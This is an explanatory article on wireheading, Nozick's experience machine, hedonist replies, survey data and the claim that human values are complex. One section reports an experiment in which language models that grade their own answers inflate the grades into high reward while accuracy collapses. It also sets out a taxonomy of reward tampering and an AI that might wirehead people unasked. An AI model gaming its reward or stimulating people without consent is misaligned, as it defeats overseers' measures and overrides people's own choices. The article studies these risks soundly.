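# Wireheading and the claim that human values cannot be reduced to pleasure or reward

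## What wireheading is and what the argument claims

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the system that generates it, instead of by obtaining what normally causes it. The usual example is a person with a switch and an electrode in the brain. When current flows, the person feels wonderful, whatever else is happening in their life. Philosophers use cases like this to ask whether pleasure is the only thing people care about. In AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, researchers worry that a machine might wirehead its users or itself. Writers in both fields often start from the observation that most people say they would refuse a life of wireheading. Some go much further and conclude that humans value many different things and that no short formula captures what they value.

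### Where the word comes from

In January 1969 the American science fiction writer Larry Niven put the idea at the centre of a murder mystery. *Galaxy* magazine published it as "The Organleggers", and reprints carry the title "Death by Ecstasy", according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025). In the story, set in 2123, police find a former asteroid miner, Owen Jennison, starved to death in his armchair, although a supermarket was one phone call away. In AbeBooks' extract from the opening of *Death by Ecstasy*, a small black cylinder sticks out of the top of his head, and a cord runs from it to a wall socket. The narrator, Gil Hamilton, is a detective and an old friend of Jennison. He calls the cylinder "a droud, a current addict's transformer", and he cannot believe that Jennison would choose to die this way. He is right, because Jennison was murdered. The plot works only if readers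 share Hamilton's disbelief, and philosophers later used a similar reaction as a premise.

Niven often gets credit for coining "wirehead" in this story, but the evidence is thin. In *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, a reader who had browsed the 1969 text reported finding "current addiction" but not "wirehead". The same reader found "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", another Gil Hamilton story, from 1973. Someone else placed the word in William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959), from memory and without a page number. These are recollections on a forum, so the date of the word remains uncertain. The idea is older than Niven's story, as the thread also mentions a Cordwainer Smith story from April 1959 with a similar device.

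In 1954, before any of this fiction appeared, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to send current into their own brains. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the term directly to those rats and leave Niven out.

### Stimulation, simulation and tampering

The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* entry, a reference page on a site for alignment research, defines wireheading in its original sense as artificial stimulation of the brain to experience pleasure, usually by electric current. The entry also gives a wider sense that covers any method of producing "counterfeit utility", meaning a good feeling that comes without the things we value. Its examples include cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling. The wider definition makes the argument hard to test because it assumes the conclusion. If wireheading by definition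 fails to deliver what we value, then pleasure cannot be all we value. The definition at the top of this section leaves open whether pleasure is all we value. It covers a drug that acts directly on the brain's reward system, but probably not gambling, because gamblers sometimes win.

Even in the narrow sense, "pleasure or reward" covers two things that may occur separately. Pleasure is a feeling, while a reward signal is a quantity, in a brain or a program, that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. A current could in principle make someone press a switch repeatedly without making them feel good. According to the Alignment Forum, there is some evidence for this, and most currently hypothesised forms of wireheading may only motivate a person to continue, but nobody has given a reason why a form that does create pleasure could not exist. Wireheading in the philosophical argument is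 therefore partly a stipulation that the pleasure is real and as great as pleasure can be.

Wireheading differs from living a simulated life, though people often discuss the two together. Robert Nozick's experience machine is an imagined device that gives a person any experiences they like, without contact with the world those experiences seem to be about. Someone inside it might seem to write a novel, raise children and quarrel with friends, whereas a wirehead has only one feeling. A person who thinks that only experiences matter could still refuse wireheading because they want varied experiences, but they could not refuse the machine for that reason. Refusing the machine therefore challenges every mental state theory, meaning every view on which a person's well-being depends only on how their experiences feel from the inside, while refusing wireheading challenges only the narrower view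 that pleasure is all that matters.

The third use of the word concerns artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that high numbers followed. If the program can get at the number itself, it can raise it without doing the task. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, complains in *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (2022) that people use "wireheading" for several different faults, and sorts them by where the agent interferes:

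| What the agent does | Examples given by Gao |
| --- | --- |
| Earns high reward in the world in a way the designers did not intend | none |
| Feeds false inputs to the function that computes the reward | sensor tampering, virtual reality |
| Changes that function | meditation, a small puzzle world |
| Tampers with the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm | drugs that mimic dopamine, setting the reward register |

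Gao uses the term "wireheading" only for the last row. Virtual reality and the drugs are in different rows, so the distinction between a simulated life and direct stimulation has an equivalent in machines.

Africa and Ting draw the boundary differently. They count any interference with how rewards are computed or observed, which would include a blocked sensor, but exclude an agent that exploits a badly written objective while leaving the measurement alone. They also tested a small case by training two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade their own answer. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an outside score set the reward. When Llama's own grades set its reward on a news summarisation task, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its measured accuracy was near 0.05. With outside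 scoring and no self-grading, its accuracy was about 0.20.

The models also overrated their summaries when the grades did not affect their reward, by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grades were the reward. Control of the reward therefore explains a good part of the inflation, but not all of it. The experiment involves only a reward signal, and its result does not depend on Llama enjoying high grades. This is the main reason to distinguish this sense of "wireheading" from the case of the person with the electrode.

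### Terminal value and two kinds of hedonism

The argument also depends on the distinction between wanting a thing for itself and wanting it for what it brings. *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the standard definitions. Intrinsic value, which some writers call terminal value, is the value something has for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value it has because of its effects on other things. Money is the usual example of something with instrumental value.

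A person can value the same thing both for itself and for what it makes possible. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives the example of taking ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post. He values the absence of pain for itself and also because it lets him get on with the post. We therefore can't tell why a person acted just from the fact that the action brought them pleasure.

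"Hedonism" is a looser word than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of pleasure remarks that claims about value, about reasons and about motivation have all gone under that one name. Everyday speech adds yet another meaning, the reckless pursuit of a good time, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside as "Folk Hedonism". Two of the philosophical claims matter here:

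- Psychological hedonism holds that pleasure and the avoidance of pain ultimately motivate all human action. It is a claim about what moves people, and evidence could refute it.
- Prudential hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. It is a claim about what is good for people, whether or not they pursue it.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that pleasure and pain govern both what we do and what we ought to do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism. Readers have understandably confused these two claims ever since.

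Suppose a woman with a few months to live is finishing a dictionary of her grandmother's language. A drug would take away her pain but leave her too drowsy to work. She refuses it, although the work gives her little joy and she does not expect to see the book in print. If she is really doing this for the sake of the dictionary, psychological hedonism is false, because her ultimate motive is neither pleasure nor relief from pain. Prudential hedonism could still be true. Its defender can accept that this was her motive and hold that those months went worse for her than they would have with the drug, even if refusing it was admirable.

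What people choose is therefore direct evidence about psychological hedonism, but it is evidence about prudential hedonism only if we also assume that what people want on reflection is a good guide to what is good for them.

### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky's essay contains most of the argument in brief. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take them. Stock answered that they would be far more fun than actual science. Yudkowsky granted that too and still refused. He also says he would not enter a simulated world full of mindless companions, even if another pill could make him forget doing so. He includes the forgetting to rule out the objection that he merely dreads knowing the truth.

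From there he argues that reducing all value to happiness sets a very high bar, because happiness would have to be the only consideration in every decision, not just the most important one. He concludes that he has many terminal values, including art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship.

The essay stops there. The further claim about length appears on a page about the complexity of value at LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place. Put in order, with the kind of evidence that bears on each step, the whole argument runs:

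1. Wireheading would give a person the most pleasure or reward. *Evidence: brain stimulation in animals and patients, and experiments that separate wanting from liking.*
2. Most people refuse it on reflection. *Evidence: thought experiments and surveys.*
3. Error, bias or hidden pleasure-seeking does not explain the refusal. *Evidence: surveys that vary the scenario, and experiments on motivation.*
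4. So people value something other than pleasure. *Evidence: choices in which people give up happiness for something else, as a check on the inference from the first three steps.*
5. No other single good passes the same test. *Evidence: thought experiments that offer one good, such as knowledge, at the expense of all the rest.*
6. So there are many terminal values. *Evidence: catalogues of what people value for its own sake.*
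7. So no short description captures them. *Evidence: information theory, and attempts to compress measured human preferences.*

This list contains three separate conclusions, and a person could accept one without accepting the next. Step 4 is only the claim that pleasure is not the sole thing people value. Someone who valued only pleasure and knowing the truth would satisfy it, so the argument also needs step 5, which writers often pass over quickly. Step 4 is also compatible with pleasure mattering a great deal. Yudkowsky says that he would not value beautiful pictures that nobody ever saw, on a screen in a closed room, and that everything he values involves people and their experiences somewhere. For him, a discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and somebody takes joy in it.

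Hidden pleasure-seeking, in step 3, is the most natural reply for hedonists. One commenter under the essay argued that if Yudkowsky values something other people do not, valuing it must make him happy, but then admitted that this might make happiness the final value by definition and not by evidence. Experiments can test the reply if it is an empirical claim about motives, but if hedonists simply call every motive "happiness", no refusal could count against it.

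The usual evidence for step 6 is a list of intrinsic goods by the moral philosopher William Frankena, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reproduces. It includes knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, achievement, adventure and a good reputation, as well as pleasure. According to the encyclopedia, almost any philosopher who has addressed the question of what has intrinsic value will find their answer on the list. LessWrong points out that the list ends with "etc.", and nobody knows how much it leaves out. LessWrong also gives a reason to expect many values that does not depend on anyone refusing wireheading. The hypothesis is that natural selection turned separate pressures into separate psychological drives, which now operate independently of their original purpose. If so, there is no reason to expect the drives to reduce to one another.

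Step 7 concerns the length of a description of human values, not the number of items in it. The thesis on LessWrong is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which roughly means that even the shortest program specifying them would be long. A related thesis, the fragility of value, is that leaving out a small part of the specification would lose most of what matters. The LessWrong page compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to someone who is 90 per cent like your friend. Its example is a future that respects every human value except novelty, in which people might replay one perfect experience for ever.

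This last step explains most of AI researchers' interest in the argument. The Alignment Forum's entry warns that a powerful system with the simple goal of increasing human happiness could wirehead everyone, possibly without asking. It adds that choosing a different feeling would not help, because the system could also stimulate people to feel in love all the time. If steps 4 to 6 hold but step 7 fails, a short specification of what people value might still exist, and the difficulty would be finding it.

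## Thought experiments about choosing pleasure, and the hedonist replies

Almost all the philosophical evidence that people would refuse a life of pleasure comes from imagined offers, the best known of which is Nozick's experience machine. In *The Experience Machine*, an extract from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines a person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain. "Superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate the brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. Anyone who can't think of enough experiences can choose from a large library that businesses have compiled by studying other people's lives. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life.

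The 1974 offer is for life, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes it as lasting two years. In the original passage, which Futility Closet's *À La Carte* (2011) reproduces, each batch of experiences lasts two years, and the person then leaves the tank briefly to choose the next one. These breaks complicate the question because even a hedonist might refuse the offer, since it would be miserable to wake up every two years and find that none of it had happened.

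In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick let people program their whole lives in advance. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines, a random device can add some uncertainty, and nobody inside remembers having plugged in. As in the 1974 version, everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to help others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick also wanted readers to set aside doubts about whether we can know what is real, and to compare the machine with an average life, not a life of torture. A person in chronic pain might reasonably accept the offer without undermining Nozick's argument.

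Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the experience machine. The first, which also comes first in the Rotman Institute of Philosophy's summary, is that people want to do certain things and not only have the experience of doing them. The second is that they want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", a phrase quoted in *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* (Maden, 2025). The third is that the machine confines people to a world that other humans designed, with no contact with any deeper reality.

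Yudkowsky's pill provides less than Nozick's machine. It replaces the joy of scientific discovery, but his description doesn't suggest that it also supplies the experience of puzzling over data or suddenly understanding a result. Someone who cared only about how life feels could turn it down and wait for a better pill. That reply doesn't work against his second case, the simulated world full of mindless companions, because all the experiences remain and another pill removes the painful knowledge that the companions are mindless. Yudkowsky also values freedom, so it matters to him whether people reached a happy state by their own efforts or someone else steered them there, even if they never find out.

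The third offer is much closer to wireheading. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (Muehlhauser, 2011), another LessWrong post, describes a machine that gives "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for the rest of an abnormally long life. The scientists who built it launch the person and the machine into deep space at nearly the speed of light, so that nobody can ever interfere. Muehlhauser told this story to people who said that pleasure motivates every human action, or that a superintelligent machine would be safe if it maximised pleasure. He reports that most people refuse the offer, but gives no count. He follows the story with neuroscience because he thinks we can misread our own desires.

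| Offer | What the person gets | What the person gives up | What a refusal counts against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nozick's machine | Any experiences, as varied as they like | Contact with the world and with other people | Every mental state theory |
| Yudkowsky's pill | The joy of discovery | The discovery, and perhaps the experience of making it | The view that joy is the whole point of science |
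| Muehlhauser's machine | Maximal pleasure | Other people, any effect on the world, and probably all variety | The view that people value only their own pleasure |

Muehlhauser's machine takes away so much at once that a refusal doesn't show what the person would miss. It could be friends, variety, or the chance to be useful to others. Nozick tried to exclude the last, but Muehlhauser did not, so a parent might refuse to leave for deep space because of their children. One commenter on the post argued that bliss without variety would not be maximal pleasure. The commenter would probably accept a whole simulated world, although the isolation bothered them.

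### What follows from a refusal

Yudkowsky's standard for reducing all value to happiness requires that no other consequence matter. A person whose values reduce this way must be indifferent between any two outcomes with the same amount of happiness, and must always prefer an outcome with more. A single exception refutes the reduction. Yudkowsky credits the point to a paper by Sober and Wilson. He also argues that the reduction makes it hard to explain how we can care about other people, since they would matter to us only as a source of the warm glow we get from helping them.

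This standard makes the reduction easy to refute, but refuting it shows little about how much anything besides pleasure matters. Suppose a woman would give up one minute of a pleasant holiday to learn whether her late brother had forgiven her, although she expects the answer to hurt. If she wants the truth for its own sake, she has a second terminal value, even if she does everything else for pleasure.

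Most philosophers thought that the machine had settled the matter for well-being too. By 2014, Dan Weijers could list twenty-eight scholars who had written that it refutes prudential hedonism and other mental state theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of getting to that conclusion. The deductive form runs roughly as follows:

1. If the great majority of reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, then reality is good for people in itself.
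2. The great majority of reasonable people do value reality as well as pleasure.
3. So reality is good for people in itself, and prudential hedonism is false.

The problem with the argument is that it infers what is good for people from what they value. Most people value wealth, but it does not follow that a monk who does not value it is making a mistake. The encyclopedia calls the argument invalid for this reason. The argument is formally valid when its first premise is written out in full, but that premise assumes the inference is sound, and a hedonist has no reason to accept it.

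The other form is an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation, according to this argument, is that reality is good for us. The conclusion is only as secure as the case against rival explanations. Hedonists have proposed several, including status quo bias, an unjustified preference for leaving things as they are.

Psychological hedonism is a claim about what motivates people, so its defenders cannot appeal to the gap between facts and values. The theory is false if even one person stays out of the experience machine for a reason that has nothing to do with pleasure or pain. Its defenders therefore have to say that everyone who stays out does so for reasons involving pleasure or pain.

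Some philosophers think people would be right to refuse to plug in because they would not survive the procedure. Nozick called plugging in a kind of suicide. Building on that remark, Ben Bramble argued in 2016 that the machine might replace your consciousness with a different one. Christopher Belshaw similarly worried about how much memory it would have to erase. "You are, as you know, nothing special", he wrote, so you would find it odd to rival Proust as a novelist. To make the experience convincing, the machine might have to change so much of your mind that the novelist would no longer be you. A hedonist can refuse on these grounds, because people who do not survive the procedure cannot feel the pleasure it promises.

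The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both worries as failures to accept the terms of the story, which implies that the same person continues. That reply seems too quick for Belshaw's version. Nozick can stipulate that the machine works, but not that someone with a largely rewritten memory is still the same person, because that is a philosophical question. Wireheading avoids this difficulty, because a person can feel wonderful without believing anything false about their life.

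### Whether refusers want pleasure after all

In 2000, Matthew Silverstein offered a more ambitious explanation of the refusals. He argued that pleasure guides how we form all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with the world. A child who enjoys finding things out might grow into an adult who wants the truth and refuses to plug in. On this view, the refusal results from the pursuit of pleasure, so it cannot count against hedonism.

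The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the reply depends on psychological hedonism, and that the machine looks like a counterexample, because people who refuse it are choosing the life they believe to be less pleasant. The hedonist has to appeal to an unconscious desire to call this a pursuit of pleasure, and Silverstein's opponents see no evidence for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* considers a more general argument for psychological hedonism, that a single motive gives a more unified explanation of what people do. But the explanation is not much more unified if it requires a hidden desire for every awkward case.

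It also matters whether Silverstein's account is about how desires arise or what they now aim at. Someone might have come to love the truth because it brought them pleasure, and now love it even when it brings none. Truth would then be their present motive, and psychological hedonism would be false of them however the desire arose.

Lin (2015) argues in *How to Use the Experience Machine* that even if Silverstein is right about how desires form, that would not support the claim that pleasure is the only thing good for us. Similarly, we may have many of our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but this does not show that our judgements about the value of reproduction are more reliable than our other judgements. Lin concedes that his reply would fail if being good for someone simply meant having the role in their desires that Silverstein assigns to pleasure. He finds that view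 implausible but does not claim to have disproved it.

A weaker version of Silverstein's reply, that dread of the tank may explain some refusals, is easier to believe. Nozick tells readers to ignore any distress they would feel about plugging in, since years of bliss would follow, but people are bad at weighing distress now against a later benefit. Some avoid the dentist even though they know they would be better off going. Experiments could measure how many refusals dread explains. It seems unlikely to explain a refusal by someone who feels no dread and gives another reason.

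Rawlette (2010), who published the paper under the name Sharon Hewitt, makes a different case for distrusting these intuitions, because we cannot see where our immediate reactions come from, and telling people to disregard a worry may not remove it. She suggests filling in concrete details that would make the worry irrelevant, after which the machine may look less bad. She also argues that hedonism could justify treating other things as ends. In the actual world, people who pursue friendship or knowledge for its own sake may get more pleasure than people who keep checking whether they are enjoying themselves. If so, a hedonist should expect people to have values that seem to conflict with hedonism.

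Rawlette's argument is the best of these replies for protecting prudential hedonism, because it predicts the refusals, so hedonists do not have to explain them away. A hedonist who accepts it can still say that pleasure is the only thing good for people, but it does not support the claim that pleasure is the only thing they care about. If people really do treat friendship as an end, then pleasure is not their only terminal value, even if they benefit from treating friendship that way.

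### Hedonists who would take the wire

Other hedonists think that people should accept wireheading, or at least a better version of it. *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay on the ethics of electrical pleasure, attributes part of the resistance to the fact that most people know about brain stimulation from experiments in which rats frantically pressed a lever. Most people dislike rats, so they are not happy for a rat in ecstasy. On this account, readers who refuse wireheading may be reacting to the image of the rat rather than to the pleasure. This is plausible for wireheading, but it does little to explain why people refuse Nozick's machine, where the person seems to write novels and fall in love.

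*Wireheading Done Right* (2016) is an attempt to make the best case for a life of constant happiness and to solve the problems with existing methods of achieving it. The essay divides euphoria into a fast kind, such as the thrill of anticipation, a slow kind, such as the comfort of a hug, and a spiritual kind, which concerns a person's view of the big picture. Drugs that produce the fast or slow kinds lose their effect and leave the user feeling worse. A method that avoided both problems could still go wrong if it produced only one kind of euphoria. Someone permanently in the fast state might take up a few exciting activities, lose interest in everything else and stop planning for old age. The essay therefore proposes changing the brain's reward system without destroying the person's judgement or ability to live among others.

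A redesign of this sort should win over people who refused only because they pictured an addict. A hedonist can defend all of its safeguards as means to pleasure, since a wirehead who forgets to eat will die early and miss years of pleasure. But suppose a reliable caretaker could keep the wirehead alive for just as long, with even more pleasure but without judgement, plans or friends. A consistent hedonist would choose the caretaker. Anyone who still wanted the safeguards would be valuing at least one of them for its own sake.

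Bramble has defended hedonism by appealing to the diversity of pleasures. "A New Defense of Hedonism" (Bramble 2016) responds to three objections that many philosophers regard as decisive, including the experience machine and the charge that hedonism is a philosophy fit for pigs. If the pleasures of love and learning differ in kind from bodily ones, a hedonist has a reason to refuse a life of a single sensation, however intense. This would explain why a hedonist might turn down ordinary wireheading, but not why people refuse Nozick's machine, which by stipulation supplies the pleasures of loving and being loved.

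Some hedonists prefer not to argue from what people would choose. They say that anyone who feels pleasure is directly aware that it is good, and that we have no equally secure reason to think anything else is good. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith responds to those who also believe that value is something over and above the natural world. He argues that we are directly aware only of how pleasure feels, and that this feeling is part of the natural world, so our awareness of it gives us no access to the extra, non-natural fact that pleasure is good. Pleasure may still be good, but his argument removes one reason for thinking that it has a special claim to be the only good.

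### Two lives that feel the same

In 2006 Roger Crisp, a defender of hedonism, described a comparison that avoids several of the problems with Nozick's offer. One life is pleasant, rich and freely chosen. The person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. The other life feels exactly the same at every moment, but the person spends all of it in an experience machine. Prudential hedonism implies that the lives are equally good for the people who live them. Most of us seem to think the first is better. In a similar pair that Shelly Kagan used in 1994, two businessmen feel equally loved and respected, but one man's family and colleagues are all pretending.

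Lin argues that this is the right way to use the machine. Nobody has to leave a familiar life or imagine having wires fitted, and the argument does not infer what is good from what people want. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set it out in three lines, with A as the person in the real world and B as the person in the machine:

1. A is higher in welfare than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A is not higher in welfare than B.
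3. Therefore hedonism is false.

A hedonist may complain that the first premise assumes what Lin is trying to prove. Lin replies that the premises of every valid argument rule out the denial of its conclusion, so this alone cannot make an argument circular. The test is whether someone could have a reason to accept the first premise before deciding about hedonism, and he thinks our intuition about the two lives is such a reason. He concludes that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not rule it out.

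Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that moral judgement distorts the intuition. A's novel and discoveries help other people, while B's achievements help nobody. A's life is therefore morally better, and we may mistake this for its being better for A. Weijers and Nicholls's scenario removes some of the difficulty, since nobody cares about B or depends on him, but A still contributes to the world. A cleaner case would be two hermits who spend their lives growing roses that nobody else ever sees, one with real roses and the other with illusory ones. Many people would probably still prefer the real roses, but with less conviction than they feel about the novelist.

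The same objection applies to Nozick's original offer. He told readers not to worry about anyone else, but they may still do so. Even a utilitarian who thinks that only pleasure has value, and that everyone's pleasure counts equally, would have a moral reason to stay out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a person could do more good by persuading two others to plug in than by plugging in alone.

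If people refuse pleasure for the sake of others, their refusals are poor evidence about what is good for the refusers themselves, but good evidence that they value something besides their own pleasure. They might still value only pleasure, but everyone's rather than just their own, which Yudkowsky allows is consistent with reducing all value to happiness. Kelly Inglis's universal pure pleasure machine (2021) is relevant here because it gives every sentient being constant bliss, without any simulated world, so there is nobody left to help. Anyone who thinks this would be a bad future, and accepts that the bliss is real, must value something other than the total amount of pleasure.

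The title of Weijers and Nicholls's paper refers to the other main objection to comparing identical lives, which is that a person can choose contact with reality without giving anything up. Nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true, so if there is any chance that reality makes a life better, it is sensible to choose it. A person may therefore choose A's life while being almost sure that the two lives are equally good.

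The case for refusing the machine depends partly on how much pleasure one would give up. Let *p* be the probability someone gives to the claim that reality makes a life better, *r* how much better it would be, in units of pleasure, and *d* the extra pleasure the machine offers. Someone who wants the best life on average should stay out whenever *p* × *r* is greater than *d*. In Crisp's comparison *d* is zero, so any probability above zero is enough. If a near-convinced hedonist gives reality a 1 per cent chance of being worth 100 units, its expected value is one unit. This person should refuse a machine that offers half a unit of extra pleasure and accept one that offers ten.

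Marginal Revolution's *Nozick's experience machine* (2006) reprints the economist David Friedman's description of a machine that gives the illusion of a life only slightly better than the one you would have had. Your income is a few thousand dollars higher, your wife is a little prettier and your children behave slightly better. Refusing this offer means giving up some pleasure, so it is better evidence against hedonism than a choice that gives up none, but a mostly convinced hedonist with a small doubt could still refuse. Such a doubt is less likely to explain refusing Nozick's much larger gain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore prefers the original trade-off between two substantial goods, despite its other faults.

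The free-extra objection is more damaging to studies that ask people to choose than to Lin's argument. Lin asks which life is better for the person, not which one you would choose. Someone who is nearly sure of hedonism can answer that the lives are probably equal and still say that they would choose A. Ordinary respondents probably do not keep these two answers apart, especially if a questionnaire does not let them say that the lives are equally good.

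### From "not pleasure alone" to many values

Even if the hedonist replies fail and most people do value something besides pleasure, pleasure and one other value would be enough to explain that. The claim that people have many values needs further evidence.

Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick’s “The Experience Machine”* summarises two more imaginary devices that Nozick proposed. A transformation machine would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be. Nozick thought that we would still not plug in, so something must matter besides our experiences and what we are like. A result machine would also produce the effects you would have had on the world, and he thought we would refuse that too. Each machine supplies something the previous one lacked, so the series looks like a way of counting the things we value.

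But one missing good could explain all three refusals. Nozick concluded that we want to live our own lives in contact with reality, and none of the machines can do that for us. A person with only two terminal values, pleasure and this kind of active living, would therefore refuse all three machines, though active living might turn out to be several values.

Yudkowsky's examples have a similar limitation. His refusal of the pill and his indifference to pictures that nobody sees both fit one principle, that joy in something real is what matters. His remark about the puppet master adds the condition that people should achieve this by their own efforts. These views go well beyond valuing pleasure alone, but they do not establish his long list of separate terminal values.

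Some hedonists have adopted a principle of this kind. A post on the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics blog observes that nothing stops a hedonist from valuing "pleasure in the real world" instead of pleasure. The post also describes a machine in which everyone shares one virtual world and has genuine relationships and achievements there. Refusing that machine would count against any theory that places no intrinsic value on being in the real world, including theories that value friendship and achievement. Fred Feldman has proposed a related view, on which the value of a pleasure depends partly on whether what the person takes pleasure in is true.

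These adjusted theories list only one good, but it has two parts. Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, argues that they ultimately fail. He thinks there must be at least two basic goods, one that can benefit a person only when they are feeling pleasure and another that can benefit them when they are not. This would support pluralism without relying on anyone's refusal to enter an experience machine, but it would not show that there are more than two goods.

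William Frankena's list has eighteen entries. Besides the goods in the previous section, they include life, health, virtue, self-expression, peace and a just distribution of good and bad things. Some entries clearly overlap, such as truth and knowledge, or beauty and aesthetic experience. Such a list records what people have claimed to value for its own sake, so we cannot determine from it alone whether some of the items are really means to others.

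One way to test whether we value something only for the happiness it brings is to look for an option that would bring more happiness than either having more of it or having less. Suppose someone says that freedom is valuable only because it makes people happy. People who can choose their own work and friends are usually happier, so a happiness maximiser with little power, such as a cautious government, might give people more freedom. But a maximiser with enough power would look for anything that produced more happiness than freedom does. If brain electrodes did, it would use them, and it would keep freedom only if freedom was part of the best method. Anyone who thinks that the wired population has lost something by losing its freedom does not value freedom only for the happiness it brings.

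The first part of this test, about what the maximiser would do, follows almost directly from the definition of maximising. The second part is an intuition about what has been lost, and hedonists can explain it in the same ways they explain refusals of the machine. The test therefore doesn't give us a new kind of evidence about pleasure, but it is useful because we can apply it to any pair of goods. For example, a powerful maximiser of achievement might assign everyone to the career in which they would achieve most, and people would again lose their freedom.

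Health is on Frankena's list, but it looks like a means to other goods. If a treatment gave people energy, a long life and freedom from pain without making their bodies healthy in any sense a doctor would recognise, it is hard to see what they would miss. Knowledge has a stronger claim to a place on the list, but it does not seem able to replace the rest. Few people would agree to know every truth if they had to spend their lives alone in a grey room, without love, pleasure or anything to do. These judgements suggest that the list should be shorter but still have more than two entries. However, they have had far less scrutiny than the reaction to Nozick's machine, and nobody should be confident about the final number.

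Pleasure may not be a single kind of thing. Moore (2026), in the summary of a July talk, lists "heterogeneity" arguments among the current objections to hedonism. The general worry behind them is that the pleasures of a hot bath and of following a proof do not seem to share any one feeling. One reply is that they share an attitude, since a pleasure is any experience that the person having it wants for its own sake. Chris Heathwood holds a theory of this sort, so Bramble classes him both as a hedonist and as someone who bases well-being on desire.

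Desire satisfaction is the most important rival to pleasure as a single principle. On the standard theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, and merely believing that they have it is not enough. If you want to write a novel and the machine only makes you think you have written one, your desire remains unsatisfied. Likewise, someone who wants friends, adventures and work that matters would be worse off as a wirehead, however good it felt. Since the theory can justify refusing pleasure with only one principle, such refusals do not show that no single principle explains what is good for people.

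Desire satisfaction theory also has difficulties with wireheading. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the common assumption that Nozick's case poses no problem for it. One difficulty is that the theory implies the machine would be good for the minority who want to plug in, while most people who dislike the machine think it would be a bad life for anybody. Another is that the wires could change what a person wants. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post argued that a proper wirehead would have their wanting stimulated as well as their liking. If this person wanted only more current, and the current never stopped, all their desires would be satisfied. A defender can say that the desires that count are the ones the person had beforehand, or the ones the person would have if they thought clearly, but then has to explain why.

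Philosophers are still working on theories of this kind. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies, 2025) starts from the idea that having a cat is good for someone because they love cats, and asks whether, for someone who hates cats, it is good not to have one or bad to have one. Either answer keeps the principle short and leaves the details to each person's attitudes. Someone who accepts such a theory can agree that people want many unrelated things for their own sake, and still say in one sentence what makes a life go well. But to apply that sentence to a particular person, they would have to find out what that person wants.

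## Surveys of whether people would enter an experience machine

Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter his machine, but he didn't run a survey. Researchers have since asked students, online workers and professional philosophers whether they would enter, and a clear majority refuses when the question stays close to his wording. That majority shrinks or disappears when researchers change details that seem unimportant. The argument from wireheading depends on people refusing because they value something besides pleasure, so it matters why their answers change.

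### Who refuses, and on what grounds

The most quoted figure comes from Dan Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014). In August 2012 Weijers surveyed four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios, chose an option and explained the choice. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a much shorter description, and 71 per cent refused to enter the machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

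Professional philosophers give similar answers. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers answered or leaned towards "no" when asked whether they would enter, and 13 per cent answered or leaned towards "yes". In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers later wondered whether they should have asked if entering is rational. A person can answer the two questions differently, since a convinced hedonist might think it rational to enter but expect to be too afraid to do it.

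The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, by Weijers's count, 34 per cent of the students who refused to enter the machine had rejected something the scenario told them to assume. Some worried that the machine would malfunction, and others wrote that they had responsibilities to other people. About 10 per cent seemed to add frightening details of their own. The encyclopedia objects that this 10 per cent includes people who called the machine unnatural, which is close to one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

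Even if we exclude every refusal in both groups, about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances remain, so roughly three-quarters would still refuse. Excluding only refusals favors the hedonist, because some of the acceptances probably rest on similar mistakes. The calculation assumes that people report their real reasons, and Weijers accepts that they may not.

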